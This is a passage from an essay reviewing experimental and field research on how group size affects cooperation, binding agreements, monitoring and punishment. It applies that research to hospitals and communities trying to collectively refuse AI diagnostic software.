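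Members of larger groups contributed more when the MPCR stayed the same. At an MPCR of 0.04, the average contribution was 10.3% in groups of 30, 15.5% in groups of 40, 20.2% in groups of 60 and 22.8% in groups of 100. The main pattern from 1988 also appears in these much larger groups. Adding members reduces cooperation when they have to share a fixed benefit, and may increase it when each new member benefits without reducing what the others get.

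Weimann and colleagues propose that contributions depend on the MPCR minus 1/N. Each euro contributed returns the MPCR to each of the N members and costs the contributor one euro, so the average net gain per member is MPCR − 1/N. The gain is 12.5 cents in the groups of 8, 3 cents in groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04, and 1 cent in groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02.

They interpret this number as a measure of how visible the shared gain is. Many people will contribute only if they expect others to, and they can expect that only if the others also see that everyone would benefit. When the number is close to zero, a player may doubt that contributing helps the group at all. Once the gain is obvious, making it bigger should have less effect.

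The researchers developed this idea after their first experiments, then tested it with eight new versions. Groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 and groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 both score 0.01 on this measure, and they gave similar amounts, 12.0% and 13.4%. In 8 of 12 statistical analyses, a curve based on the measure fitted the results better than any alternative.

One alternative is the minimal profitable coalition, the smallest share of members who must contribute for the contributors to do as well as if nobody had contributed. In the hospital example, this is four hospitals out of ten, since each of the four would then receive 2 million dollars in benefits for the 2 million it spends. The share is half both in groups of 8 with an MPCR of 0.25 and in groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02. The groups of 8 gave twice as much as the groups of 100, although the two should have given the same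 if this share determined behaviour.

The evidence supports the formula better than the interpretation. Weimann and colleagues inferred how visible the shared benefit was from a number based on the payoffs, but that number also measures how much good a contribution does, so players may give more because giving achieves more. If visibility drives cooperation, a campaign to keep human diagnosticians could persuade more hospitals to take part by publicizing the shared benefit. If hospitals respond to the benefit itself, publicity will do little unless they were underestimating it.

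### What was left by the last round

Averages over ten rounds don't show how far contributions fell. Groups of 8 gave 12.6% in the last round, about 30% of what they gave in the first. Groups of 100 gave 7.7% in the last round with the higher MPCR, about a fifth of their starting level, and 3.7% with the lower one, about a ninth.

These figures follow the order that Weimann and colleagues' measure predicts. Groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.12 gave more in the last round than groups of 8, so size alone did not cause the collapse. But visibility does not explain the decline across rounds, because the payoff rule stayed the same and players had more time to understand it. The researchers explain the decline using work by the economists Fischbacher and Gächter, who found that many people try to match what others give but fall slightly short. This lowers the average a little each round, and people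 then adjust to the lower average.

The groups of 8 also differed from one another much more than the groups of 100 did. In the last round, the standard deviation across groups was about 10 percentage points for groups of 8 and less than 1 for groups of 100. This is partly because unusual people have less effect on the average of a large group, but it still means that some small groups kept contributing long after others had stopped. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports a similar split in a game with 2,591 villagers in Honduras, where some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others into lasting free riding. If many small towns each tried to refuse an AI system, a few might succeed even if the typical town failed.

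The last round is also a harsh test of cooperation, because players know nobody can respond to what they do. Isaac and colleagues found that contributions fell more slowly in longer games. In one group of ten experienced players, contributions started at 51% and were still at 19.2% in round 60. Hospitals that keep their doctors have no announced final round, so their cooperation might last longer than the ten-round games suggest.

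Even so, a low rate of cooperation, such as 8%, may be too little to sustain a refusal, although it would disprove Olson's strongest prediction. In the game, a tenth of the possible contributions produces a tenth of the possible gain, but a refusal may need a minimum number of participants. Suppose a medical school will continue to train diagnosticians only if six of the region's ten hospitals offer places to trainees. If only one or two do, they pay for their doctors and the course still closes, leaving the region without diagnosticians.

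### When small groups do better

Nosenzo and colleagues ran an experiment with 364 students at the University of Nottingham. With an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 8 gave 23% and groups of 4 gave 11%, in line with earlier studies. With an MPCR of 0.75, smaller groups generally gave more. Pairs gave 72%, groups of 3 gave 55%, groups of 4 gave 65% and groups of 8 gave 49%. Groups of every size started by giving between 71% and 77%, but contributions fell faster in the larger groups.

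Nosenzo and colleagues discuss the "bad apple" hypothesis as one explanation. Many people cooperate only while everyone else does, so a single free rider can make cooperation collapse, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. They suggest that when cooperation starts low, the larger total benefit in a big group can raise it. When cooperation is already high, it has less room to rise, and the difficulty of keeping everyone cooperating matters more. A refusal of AI that begins with wide support is closer to this second situation.

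They also review experiments in which participants play competing firms. Pairs of firms often manage to restrict output and keep prices high. As more firms enter, they compete harder and may produce even more than theory predicts. Hospitals that agree to avoid diagnostic software resemble firms that restrict output, so these experiments are probably a better guide to such agreements than the public goods game. In them, smaller groups cooperate more.

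*Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence that larger groups can cooperate less. Players in groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 chose between cooperating and defecting, and could change their choice at any moment. Each player earned points at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, regardless of group size. Players cooperated 57% of the time in pairs but only 13% of the time in groups of nine. Groups of two or three learned to cooperate more over repeated games, but larger groups did not.

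This result seems to contradict the experiments in which larger groups gave more, but the payoffs explain much of the difference. In the simplest version of the game, a player who cooperates gives up 4 points, and the other players receive 8 points in total. That total is fixed, as in Olson's argument, so larger groups divide it among more people. In a pair, the partner receives all 8 points, while in a group of nine, each of the other eight players receives 1.

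Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what others will do. They kept the temptation to defect from a fully cooperating group the same at every size, so players could in principle have sustained cooperation as easily in a group of nine as in a pair. But a player in a group of nine has to trust eight people instead of one.

Other recent work also points to expectations. In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2025) asked the same people how much they would contribute in groups of different sizes, depending on what others gave. The share of people who would cooperate if others did was the same at every size. But their choices implied that they expected others to be more cooperative in larger groups, and they were right. Marino Fages measured preferences and beliefs separately and also traced differences in contributions to beliefs. If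 beliefs explain these differences, group size may matter mainly by changing what people expect of one another, and those expectations could rise or fall with size depending on the payoffs.

*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) combined six decades of research on dilemmas of this kind and found inconsistent support for an effect of group size. This is unsurprising if the total benefit grew with the group in some studies and was fixed in others.

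### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that how much each abstainer's sacrifice helps others can matter more than group size. In Weimann and colleagues' groups of 100, doubling the MPCR (the return each member gets from one unit contributed) from 0.02 to 0.04 raised average contributions by 9.4 percentage points. Increasing the group from 60 to 100 members raised them by less than 3 points. A hospital that keeps a training programme may supply doctors to the whole region, so keeping it does some good even if several other hospitals automate. A small company that keeps its human bookkeepers may do almost nothing for other companies or their staff. The hospitals would therefore be more likely to cooperate than the small companies, even if there were more hospitals.

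Competition makes refusing AI harder than contributing in the game. A player in the group of 8 loses 90 cents by contributing 120, whether or not the others contribute. A hospital loses more by keeping its doctors once its neighbours have automated and cut their prices, so the pressure to adopt AI grows as more of them do so. A group of hospitals that refuses AI can also lose patients to a hospital across the border, while players in the game have no rivals outside their group. The experiments are therefore evidence about cooperation within a group, but they show very little about how well it can withstand outside competition.

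Anonymity, on the other hand, probably makes small groups look worse than they are. Weimann and colleagues point out that members of real small groups usually talk face to face and care about their reputations, which Olson counted among the advantages of small groups. The directors of a town's two hospitals, for example, would know if the other had broken a promise. The games also prevented players from punishing free riders or adopting a binding rule. Detemple and Kosfeld study the adoption of such rules separately in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*.

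Most players were students with little at stake. In the 2019 experiments, they earned about 15 euros for 90 minutes. Diederich and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of larger groups isn't limited to students, but no player in any of the experiments had to risk a business or a job.

People may also refuse AI for reasons that the money game leaves out, such as a belief that a human should deliver a diagnosis. *CO2 Emission Reduction*, by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, tested whether cooperation lasts longer when people care about what their contributions buy. Players could keep their 120 cents per round or spend them on European carbon emission permits, which the researchers then withdrew from the market. Contributors got practically nothing back. In groups of 60, contributions started at 26.3% and ended at 23.4%, while in a money game of the same size they fell from 40.4%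 to 10.3%. Groups of 30 contributed about as much to buying permits as groups of 60.

The researchers attribute this to players comparing themselves with the wider public, whose efforts did not change during the experiment, instead of with the people in the laboratory. This is encouraging for refusals based on conviction, but hospital directors watch their neighbours closely and may behave more like players in the money game. Players also gave up only around 25 cents per round. Weimann and colleagues describe an earlier study by Goeschl and others, in which people's generosity in a standard public goods game only weakly predicted how much they spent on emission permits. The two tasks differed in structure, which may partly explain the weak link, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about predicting real refusals from games.

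Players in the standard game also know exactly what a contribution is worth, while nobody knows the value of keeping human diagnosticians. *Group size and common value public goods*, a 2026 working paper, reports an experiment in which each player received private information about the uncertain return on contributions and sent a message to the group before deciding. Players exaggerated the return more often in larger groups, but the messages made decisions more efficient at every group size. Large campaigns for human diagnosis may therefore contain more exaggeration than small ones and still help people decide when cooperation is worthwhile.

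## Is it harder for larger groups to agree on a binding rule?

Unlike players in the standard public goods game, hospitals can bind one another. Ten hospitals could sign a contract that fines any signatory for dismissing its diagnosticians. But each hospital would most like the others to sign while it stays out, a problem Olson pointed out with such schemes.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether groups of four could overcome this problem, and Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the test with groups of up to twelve. Their results are the strongest recent experimental evidence that larger groups are at a disadvantage.

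### Unanimous agreement among volunteers

Each round of the game has three stages. First, every player privately decides whether to volunteer to commit all their money to the common account. The volunteers then learn how many of them there are and vote on whether to go ahead, and a single "no" cancels the agreement. In the last stage, if the vote passed, the volunteers automatically contribute everything and pay a small fee, while the others contribute as much as they like. If the vote failed, all players decide how much to contribute.

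Groups of four contributed much more when they could form agreements. Kosfeld and colleagues gave each player 20 points per round, and with an MPCR of 0.4, players contributed an average of 10.6 points with the option of an agreement and 5.0 without it. But players usually rejected agreements that left somebody out. When three of the four volunteered, they approved only 23% of the agreements, even though each would have ended with about 23 points by going ahead, against 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player would have received 44. Players approved 69% of the agreements that covered all four, and 94% in the last five rounds.

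Governments sometimes reason the same way. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that in 2006 a Dutch advisory council told its government not to follow the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases too closely, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified it.

Detemple and Kosfeld recruited 308 students and put them in 14 groups of 4, 15 groups of 8 and 11 groups of 12. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. Players received 10 points per round, and joining an agreement cost 1 point. Each point contributed produced 2.4 points for the group at every size, so the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.6, 0.3 or 0.2. An agreement that covered a given share of the group was therefore equally profitable at every size. If three of four players or nine of twelve committed, each member ended with 17 points and each outsider who gave nothing ended with 28. If everybody committed,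 each player ended with 23.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a binding agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Share of proposed agreements that covered everybody | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval rate when at least three-quarters, but not all, had volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |

Larger groups still agreed less often after practice. In the last ten rounds, agreements formed 43% of the time in groups of 4, 17% in groups of 8 and 15% in groups of 12.

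Contributions fell in larger groups partly because members gave less voluntarily when no agreement formed, as expected when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) falls. The share of rounds with an agreement is therefore better evidence than contributions of how hard it is to agree.

### Why one objector is enough

Some agreements covered at least three-quarters of the group but not all of it. About 20% of the players who voted on these agreements rejected every one, yet the same players approved at least 96% of the agreements that covered everybody. They were apparently willing to commit their money but not to let an outsider profit from it. One such objector was enough to block an agreement. Objectors made up about the same share of large groups as of small ones, so a larger group was more likely to contain at least one.

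If each person independently has a 20% chance of being an objector, a group of n people has a 1 − 0.8^n chance of containing at least one. The table compares this with what Detemple and Kosfeld observed, and also shows the chance that objectors would outnumber everyone else.

| | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated chance of at least one objector | 59% | 83% | 93% |
| Observed share of groups with at least one | 42% | 77% | 90% |
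| Calculated chance that objectors are a majority | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The observed shares are lower than the calculated ones, especially for groups of 4. But only 10 to 13 groups of each size voted on such agreements, so chance could explain the difference.

The individual votes also suggest that larger groups have more trouble agreeing because more people must all vote yes. When all but one member had volunteered, 76% of the volunteers in groups of 4 voted yes, compared with 70% in groups of 8 and 90% in groups of 12. If they voted independently at those rates, the volunteers would agree unanimously 44% of the time in groups of 4, 8% in groups of 8 and 31% in groups of 12. The actual approval rates were 44%, 12% and 28%. Volunteers in groups of 12 were, if anything, more willing to accept an agreement that left one member out, yet they reached one less often than groups of 4 did.

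Size is a disadvantage in this game because some people would give up money to avoid an unfair arrangement. If all the players cared only about money, the theory predicts that half of each group would commit and let the other half free ride, whether the group had four members or twelve. This differs from Olson's explanation, which was that large groups failed because their members were self-interested.

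Large groups also had more trouble winning over people who had not volunteered. After a nearly complete agreement failed, 45% of these holdouts volunteered in the next round in groups of 4, compared with 28% in the larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld find this striking because everyone would gain from a complete agreement, and they suggest that social pressure may weaken as groups grow.

Another possible explanation is that the payoffs made holding out more tempting in larger groups, because members got back less from their own contributions. If the others went ahead, a lone holdout would earn 28 points in a group of 4, 31 in a group of 8 and 32 in a group of 12, compared with 23 for joining a complete agreement. The ten hospitals' return stays the same when more hospitals join, so holding out would not become more tempting as the group grew. The experiment may therefore overstate the disadvantage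 of size for public goods of this kind.

The players were also anonymous and could not talk to each other. If a hospital director objected to a contract because one hospital had stayed out, the other directors would talk to her. They might persuade her, offer her something in return for agreeing, or persuade the other hospital to join. Such discussion would probably make agreement easier at every group size, but it takes longer to win over three objectors than one.

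### What changes under majority rule

With a majority vote, the same objectors would rarely block the proposal. The chance that they outnumber the others is small in a group of 4 and falls as the group grows (last row of the table). If a tie also defeats the proposal, the chance of failure is 18% for 4 people, 6% for 8 and 2% for 12. Larger groups are therefore less likely to agree if the vote must be unanimous, but can be more likely to agree under majority rule, even when people's views are the same in both cases.

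Detemple and Kosfeld point out that groups often cannot switch to majority rule, because nobody has the authority to impose the result on those who lose. If ten independent hospitals decided by majority vote among volunteers, a hospital that feared losing could decline to volunteer. A political unit such as a county has this authority, so its law would bind even the hospitals that opposed it.

Such a law also removes much of what the objectors disliked, since it binds every hospital in the county. The hospital across the border is still exempt, and some voters may refuse to accept the burdens of a rule that doesn't apply to it. Under majority rule, these voters can block the law only if most voters agree with them.

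A large voting body is more likely than a small one to pass a proposal if the share of people who support it is above the share of votes required, and less likely if it is below. Miller and Vanberg (2014) make this point in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* for majority and unanimity rules, assuming that each person's chance of voting yes doesn't depend on the size of the group. Suppose each member of a council has a 60% chance of supporting a rule on AI, independently of the others. A council of three needs two votes for either a simple majority or two-thirds, and passes the rule about 65% of the time. A council of 99 passes it about 98% of the time by simple majority, but only about 11% of the time if it needs two-thirds.

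Large bodies are therefore more predictable, which helps a restriction on AI only if enough people want it. If each member has a 40% chance of supporting the rule, a council of three passes it by majority vote 35% of the time, while a council of 99 does so about 2% of the time. A country that let many tiny councils decide would get some local restrictions even if most of its citizens opposed them. In practice, people in the same town often share an employer or a newspaper, so their votes are not independent and the difference between small and large bodies is smaller.

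The calculation also assumes that everybody votes on the same fixed proposal. Miller and Vanberg had 101 people at Oxford bargain in groups of three or seven over how to divide a sum of money. One member proposed a division, everyone voted, and the sum shrank by half if the proposal failed. Under majority rule, 88% of first proposals passed in groups of three and 75% in groups of seven. Under unanimity, the figures were 74% and 67%. Size made agreement harder under both rules, and its effect was no smaller under majority rule, although the researchers had expected it to be.

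They found that proposers in the larger groups demanded more relative to an equal share, and that many voters rejected offers below an equal share. A large legislature might easily pass a law that only requires a doctor to read every scan, but spend years on one that adds exemptions for rural hospitals and a compensation fund, because there is more to bargain over.

Towns and states usually legislate by some form of majority, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it. Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment is therefore much more informative about treaties and private pacts than about ordinary laws. They observe that the Paris climate agreement relies on voluntary targets instead of formal enforcement, while the European Union's emissions trading system uses majority voting backed by existing institutions. For a treaty, the size that matters is the number of parties, so a rule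 for AI would need twelve consents among twelve villages but only two between two countries of 300 million people.

### Waiting for others to act first

Even before a vote, supporters of a law may each wait to see whether others will campaign for it. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models this situation. Each of a group's n members receives a benefit v once at least m of them have acted. Members know their own cost of acting but not anyone else's. In every period, those who have not yet acted see how many others have, then decide whether to act. Members who act cannot withdraw or recover the cost, and everyone prefers success sooner.

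Waiting is common in practice. Battaglini and Palfrey note that countries took an average of 810 days to ratify the United Nations climate convention of 1992, and that more than two years passed before half had ratified it.

If one volunteer is enough, larger groups do better. Each member is less willing to act, because somebody else might, but the extra potential volunteers more than make up for this. The group always succeeds eventually if at least one member's cost is below v. This partly answers Olson's worry that several willing people might each wait for another to act, since in the model they do wait, but one of them eventually acts.

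When success requires more than one volunteer, the effort can stop for good. Members who would lose little by volunteering tend to act early, so each period without a new volunteer suggests that the remaining members would lose a lot. They become pessimistic and may give up even though enough of them would have gained from success. A group of any size may succeed, or it may stall after its first volunteers have already taken their losses.

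As the group becomes very large, the outcome depends on how quickly m grows. If m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), the group can succeed almost immediately and with near certainty. This is one possible equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by acting differently, but the group may not settle on it. If m grows faster than n^(2/3), every member's expected benefit shrinks towards zero in every equilibrium.

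The exponent comes from the chance that one person's action decides the outcome. Leaving later periods aside, a self-interested member acts only if the cost is below v multiplied by this chance. When m is a small share of n, the chance is at most about 1/√(2πm), or 0.4/√m. If members' costs are spread evenly between zero and v, the share of members willing to act cannot exceed this chance. Success requires a share of m/n, so m/n can be at most roughly 1/√m, and m at most roughly n^(2/3).

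Suppose a campaign needs a tenth of the group to take part. In a group of 100, it needs 10 people, and each has at most a 13% chance of being decisive, so a tenth of the members might be willing. In a group of 1,000, it needs 100 people, the chance is at most about 4%, and too few will join. In a group of 10,000, the chance is at most 1.3%. But if the campaign needs only 10 people whatever the group's size, the maximum stays at about 13%, and a group of 10,000 should easily find them.

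Battaglini and Palfrey call this the "Curse of Large Numbers". It applies whenever success requires a fixed share of the members, however small. In the model, large groups therefore have the advantage in tasks that need about the same number of people whatever the group's size, such as a lawsuit that needs a dozen plaintiffs to sue a hospital chain. Small groups are better placed to sustain a voluntary pact that collapses unless six in ten hospitals keep their diagnosticians.

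The model probably overstates the curse for actions that take little effort, such as voting and signing petitions, which Olson treated as a partial exception. If a region holds a referendum only after 5% of its voters sign a petition, the model predicts that a large enough region will never hold one. But if more than 5% of voters would sign simply because they think it is right, the petition succeeds however large the region is. Few hospitals would spend 2 million dollars a year for that reason alone, so the curse is more believable for hospitals.

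Organisation can also help. In *Organizing for Collective Action* (2023), Battaglini and Palfrey study groups whose members report their costs to an organisation, which then asks some of them to act. Members must have good reason to report honestly and to do what the organisation asks. They find that even the best such organisation cannot change whether an extremely large group eventually succeeds or fails. But where the chance of success falls towards zero as the group grows, an organisation makes it fall much more slowly, and even very large groups can keep a significant chance. A hundred hospitals that already belong to an association might therefore sustain a pact that a hundred unconnected hospitals could not.

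## Does enforcing a rule get harder as groups grow?

If a hundred hospitals promise to keep their diagnosticians, a few might still let software read the scans and have a doctor sign the results unread. Somebody has to monitor whether members keep the promise, but monitoring is itself a public good. If one hospital pays an investigator who exposes a cheat, every honest hospital benefits, including those that paid nothing, so each would rather let another pay. Punishment has the same problem. A director who publicly accuses a colleague makes an enemy, while the other directors benefit from the deterrent without making one. Economists call leaving enforcement to others second-order free riding.

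Group size has two opposite effects on the cost of monitoring. An investigator earns the same salary whether she watches two hospitals or ten, so each member of a small group pays a larger share of it. A large group splits her salary among more members, but it also has more members to watch, and the cost of watching them may rise faster than their number.

### Why medium-sized villages could pay for guards

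Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied this trade-off in Kumaon, a region of the Indian Himalaya where village councils manage forests. Each household has a reason to take more wood than the forest can replace, so a council that wants to protect its forest needs someone to watch the households. The study is about councils that pay a third party, such as a guard, to do this.

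Agrawal and Goyal's model has two main assumptions. Monitoring is lumpy, so a village cannot hire a tenth of a guard. And a village cannot fully keep people out of its forest, so households can benefit from the guard without paying for him. Agrawal and Goyal also argue that the cost of monitoring rises faster than group size. Under these assumptions, small villages struggle to pay for even one guard, large villages struggle to pay for enough guarding, and medium-sized villages are the most likely to manage it.

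As an invented example of how the two effects combine, suppose a guard costs a village at least 1,000 rupees a year and watching n households adds another 0.1 × n² rupees.

| Households | Total cost (rupees) | Cost per household (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,040 | 52 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 26,000 | 52 |

If each household will pay up to 30 rupees, only villages of 39 to 261 households can afford protection. If watching instead adds a flat 10 rupees per household, the cost per household keeps falling as the village grows, and every village of 50 or more households can afford protection. The fixed cost alone explains why small villages fail, but large villages fail only if the total cost of watching rises faster than the number of households.

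Agrawal and Goyal compared their prediction with data on 28 forest councils. The medium-sized councils raised enough money for monitoring, while the small and large ones did badly. With only 28 councils, a few unusual villages could strongly affect the pattern. The councils had to raise the money themselves, whereas a county or a country can tax its residents to pay for inspectors. Large political units may therefore avoid some of the trouble large villages had.

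It is also unclear whether inspecting hospitals becomes more expensive per hospital as their number grows. Inspecting one hospital takes no more work because another exists 200 miles away. The cost per hospital might rise if inspectors also had to trace scans that hospitals secretly sent one another to be read by software, since ten hospitals form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. But for ordinary visits, hospitals seem more likely to share the small Kumaon groups' difficulty in paying for a first inspector than the large groups' difficulty in paying for enough of them.

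### Forest patrols in Wolong

Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, 2013) found a similar pattern among much smaller groups in China's Wolong Nature Reserve. In 2001 the reserve introduced a programme that paid local households to watch for illegal logging. Its managers assigned each parcel of forest to between 1 and 16 households, which decided how to patrol it. Officials regularly inspected the parcels. If they found illegal logging, every household assigned to that parcel lost part of its payment, unless the households had reported the culprits. People who reported illegal logging also received a cash reward.

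Households in groups of eight or nine patrolled the most, about 9.2 working days a year each. Forest cover also grew most in parcels with nine households, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007. On the curve that Yang and colleagues fitted to 151 parcels, the gain was about 9% with one household and about 11% with 16.

They then surveyed 113 households in groups of two or more to find out why. Each additional household in a group made a member 15% more likely to skip patrols altogether, as Olson would expect. But larger groups were also more likely to punish members who did so. Each additional household strengthened this enforcement by 10%, and strong enforcement reduced free riding by 52%. Yang and colleagues suggest that members of larger groups were more willing to enforce the rules because they risked damaging their relationships with more people.

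These figures show both effects, but they don't explain why performance peaks at nine households. Multiplying the last two suggests that the extra enforcement offset only about a third of the extra free riding. For performance to rise and then fall, the balance between the two effects must change as groups grow. Yang and colleagues think it does, but their analysis of the mechanisms estimates only an average strength for each effect.

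The reserve assigned households to groups and parcels, which makes the evidence stronger than a simple comparison of villages. The results can't be due to keen households choosing to form groups of nine. The assignment was not random, however, since larger groups received more distant parcels and slightly higher payments. Yang and colleagues checked both differences and found that neither accounted for the peak.

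Nine households made a medium-sized group in Wolong but would be a tiny village in Kumaon. Yang and colleagues expect the best size to depend on local conditions. One important condition in Wolong was that a large organisation supported the small groups. The reserve paid the patrols, inspected their work and caught loggers at two checkpoints on the only main road. Nine hospitals that monitored one another might likewise do well with a national inspectorate supporting them and badly without one.

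### Does size cause success or result from it?

In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, Poteete and Ostrom (2004) raised a more general problem with comparing groups of different sizes. They reviewed forest research by an international network of scholars and argued that a group's size may be as much a sign of its institutions' success as a cause of it. If a village protects its forest, neighbours have a reason to join and young families have a reason to stay, but they may not do so if it has cut down its trees. A researcher who arrived later would find the worst forests among the smallest groups, even if their size had done no harm.

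The objection applies more to the Kumaon councils than to Wolong, where the reserve's managers set group sizes. Poteete and Ostrom did not dismiss size altogether, because they found signs that medium-sized groups did best at some tasks. They also found that heterogeneity (differences between members in wealth, interests or identity) did not prevent every kind of cooperation, and that institutions could reduce such differences or compensate for them. For example, a council might let herders and woodcutters use the forest at different times of year.

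Another paper titled *Group Size and Collective Action*, by Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett (2019), reviews several studies with similar problems. One found that larger irrigation communities in South India managed their water less well, but the communities may also have differed in other ways. Another found that fruit pickers cooperated better in small teams. The number of pickers in each field depended on how much fruit the farm expected them to pick, so the researchers could not be certain that team size made the difference.

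Cocciolo and colleagues set out to avoid this problem in rural Bangladesh, where natural arsenic contaminates many shallow wells. They worked with a Bangladeshi charity that offered communities safe, deep wells and paid at least 90% of the cost, which was about $700 per well. Residents had to agree unanimously at a meeting on where to put the wells, persuade a landowner to keep each site open to everyone, and in some communities raise the remaining 10% in money or labour.

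The researchers treated a local area of up to 250 households as one community, but divided an area with slightly more than 250 into two. An area of 249 households therefore made decisions as one group, while a similar area of 251 made them as two groups of about 125. The researchers offered both about the same number of wells per household, and nothing else important should change at 250 households, so differences between such areas can be put down to group size. The table shows their estimates for both community sizes.

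| | 125 households | 250 households |
|---|---|---|
| Households that sent a woman to the meeting | 32% | 23% |
| Meeting time per well offered | 79 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Possible sites discussed per well offered | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Households that contributed to each well, where the community raised its share | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Wells offered that the charity tried to install | 65% | 70% |
| Drinking and cooking water that came from the new wells | 8.0% | 3.4% |

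Participation fell sharply in the larger communities, and the differences in the first four rows are statistically significant. Yet the larger communities did no worse at getting wells. A community's share of the cost was only about $70 per well, which three households could raise almost as easily as nine could. This fits the argument in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* that large groups have little trouble with tasks that need only a few people.

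After installation, households in the larger communities appeared to use the new wells less, and arsenic contamination appeared to fall less there, but these estimates are so imprecise that there may have been no difference. Cocciolo and colleagues suggest that influential families may have found it easier to secure the benefits for themselves when fewer neighbours took part, but their paper does not test this by examining where the wells went.

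If they are right, a large region could adopt a rule on AI and then enforce it badly. A few determined campaigners might get a law passed requiring doctors to read every scan. The following year, when the region decided how many inspectors to hire and which hospitals they should visit, the largest hospitals would still be involved, but few of the law's supporters would be watching. The same might happen in a small town, but a higher proportion of residents would probably have taken part in the original decision and would notice if nobody enforced it.

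### Can outsiders set up monitoring?

The villages in Kumaon that hired guards chose to do so themselves, so they may have been unusually determined to protect their forests. Tara Slough and colleagues tested whether monitoring also works when governments or charities introduce it, using coordinated trials in 747 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Purohit summarises the trials in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*. Slough's team randomly chose 400 of the communities to receive a monitoring programme and compared them with the other 347. The programmes trained and paid local people to monitor a forest or water source for at least a year, and shared the findings with their neighbours.

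Monitoring modestly reduced overuse and pollution, with the largest effects where those problems were worst. Residents also knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it, but they did not become consistently more willing to protect it themselves. They became more willing in Liberia and less willing in Peru, where the main threat came from outsiders. This suggests monitoring can change behaviour without first making people more public-spirited, which is encouraging for rules on AI that some hospitals accept only reluctantly.

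In five countries, at least 80% of the communities carried out monitoring in every quarter of the year, but in Brazil far fewer did. Purohit reports that the organisations running the programme there had a weaker local presence and that the instruments for measuring groundwater did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that communities were less likely to take up monitoring when their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating. Large communities might have more of this trouble, but a small one with feuding leaders could have it too. Purohit's summary does not compare large and small communities, so the trials are better evidence that monitoring works than that it works best at any particular size.

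Anyone walking through a forest can see a stump, but measuring how much groundwater a neighbour has pumped requires an instrument. The Brazilian communities struggled partly because the equipment they needed did not always work. Like groundwater pumping, a hospital's use of diagnostic software is invisible from outside, and checking it may require even more specialised tools.

### Punishing cheats in a group of 40

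Detecting a cheat doesn't help unless somebody is willing to impose a penalty. Economists have studied this by adding a stage after each round of the public goods game, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. A purely selfish player would never do so, but in experiments with groups of four, many people punished low contributors, and contributions rose as a result.

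Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011), in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, tested whether punishment works in larger groups. In their experiment, 560 students at a Chinese university played in groups of 4 or 40. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and every token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target. The marginal per capita return was 0.4 in the groups of four and in half of the groups of 40. In the other half it was 0.04, so the same total benefit was split among ten times as many people as in the groups of four.

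With a return of 0.4, punishment raised contributions about as much in groups of 40 as in groups of 4. With a return of 0.04, punishment raised contributions at first, but by the last round there was only weak evidence that it still did. Similarly, in games without punishment, larger groups cooperate less mainly when members have to share a fixed benefit.

The large groups had to spend more on punishment for the same effect, though. With a return of 0.4, they spent significantly more per head than groups of four. With a return of 0.04, they spent about as much per head as the small groups but achieved less. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination, because players could not see whom the others were about to punish.

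They give the example of a group in which a quarter of the members contribute little. In a group of four, three members can each spend one token on punishing the fourth, who loses nine tokens. In a group of 40, thirty members can each spend one token on punishing the ten low contributors. If they spread the punishment evenly, each low contributor also loses nine tokens. But if each punisher picks a target at random, about 41% of the low contributors will lose less than that, including about 4% who will lose nothing. Others will lose much more than was needed to change their behaviour. In the experiment, low contributors were more likely to escape punishment in the groups of 40 with the low return.

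An earlier experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter, which Xu and colleagues discuss, found some evidence that people in groups of ten punished less than people in groups of five, apparently because they left punishing to others. The larger number of potential punishers mostly made up for this. However, Marco Casari pointed out that each token spent on punishment did more damage in Carpenter's larger groups, which may have hidden some of the disadvantage of size.

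A political unit can avoid much of the coordination problem by giving one official the job of imposing fines. She can impose one fine, of the same size, on every hospital that breaks the rule, without wondering whether somebody else will do it. Ten hospitals with a voluntary pact could hire someone to do a similar job. If they instead rely on directors to shun colleagues who cheat, the experiment suggests that the directors will need to care more about the outcome as the group grows.

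The results are limited because only six groups of 40 played with each return. Players could also see exactly what every other member had contributed, and Carpenter found that contributions could suffer when players could observe only some of the others. Hospitals that want to enforce a rule on AI may not be able to observe anyone.

### AI use is hard to see

A forest guard can tell from a stump that somebody has cut down a tree, but a doctor's signature approving a software diagnosis doesn't show whether the doctor looked at the scan. An inspector could look for indirect signs, such as a doctor who approved 200 scans in an hour, but a hospital that expected this could delay the approvals. The inspector might then need access to the hospital's computer records and enough technical knowledge to tell whether someone had altered them.

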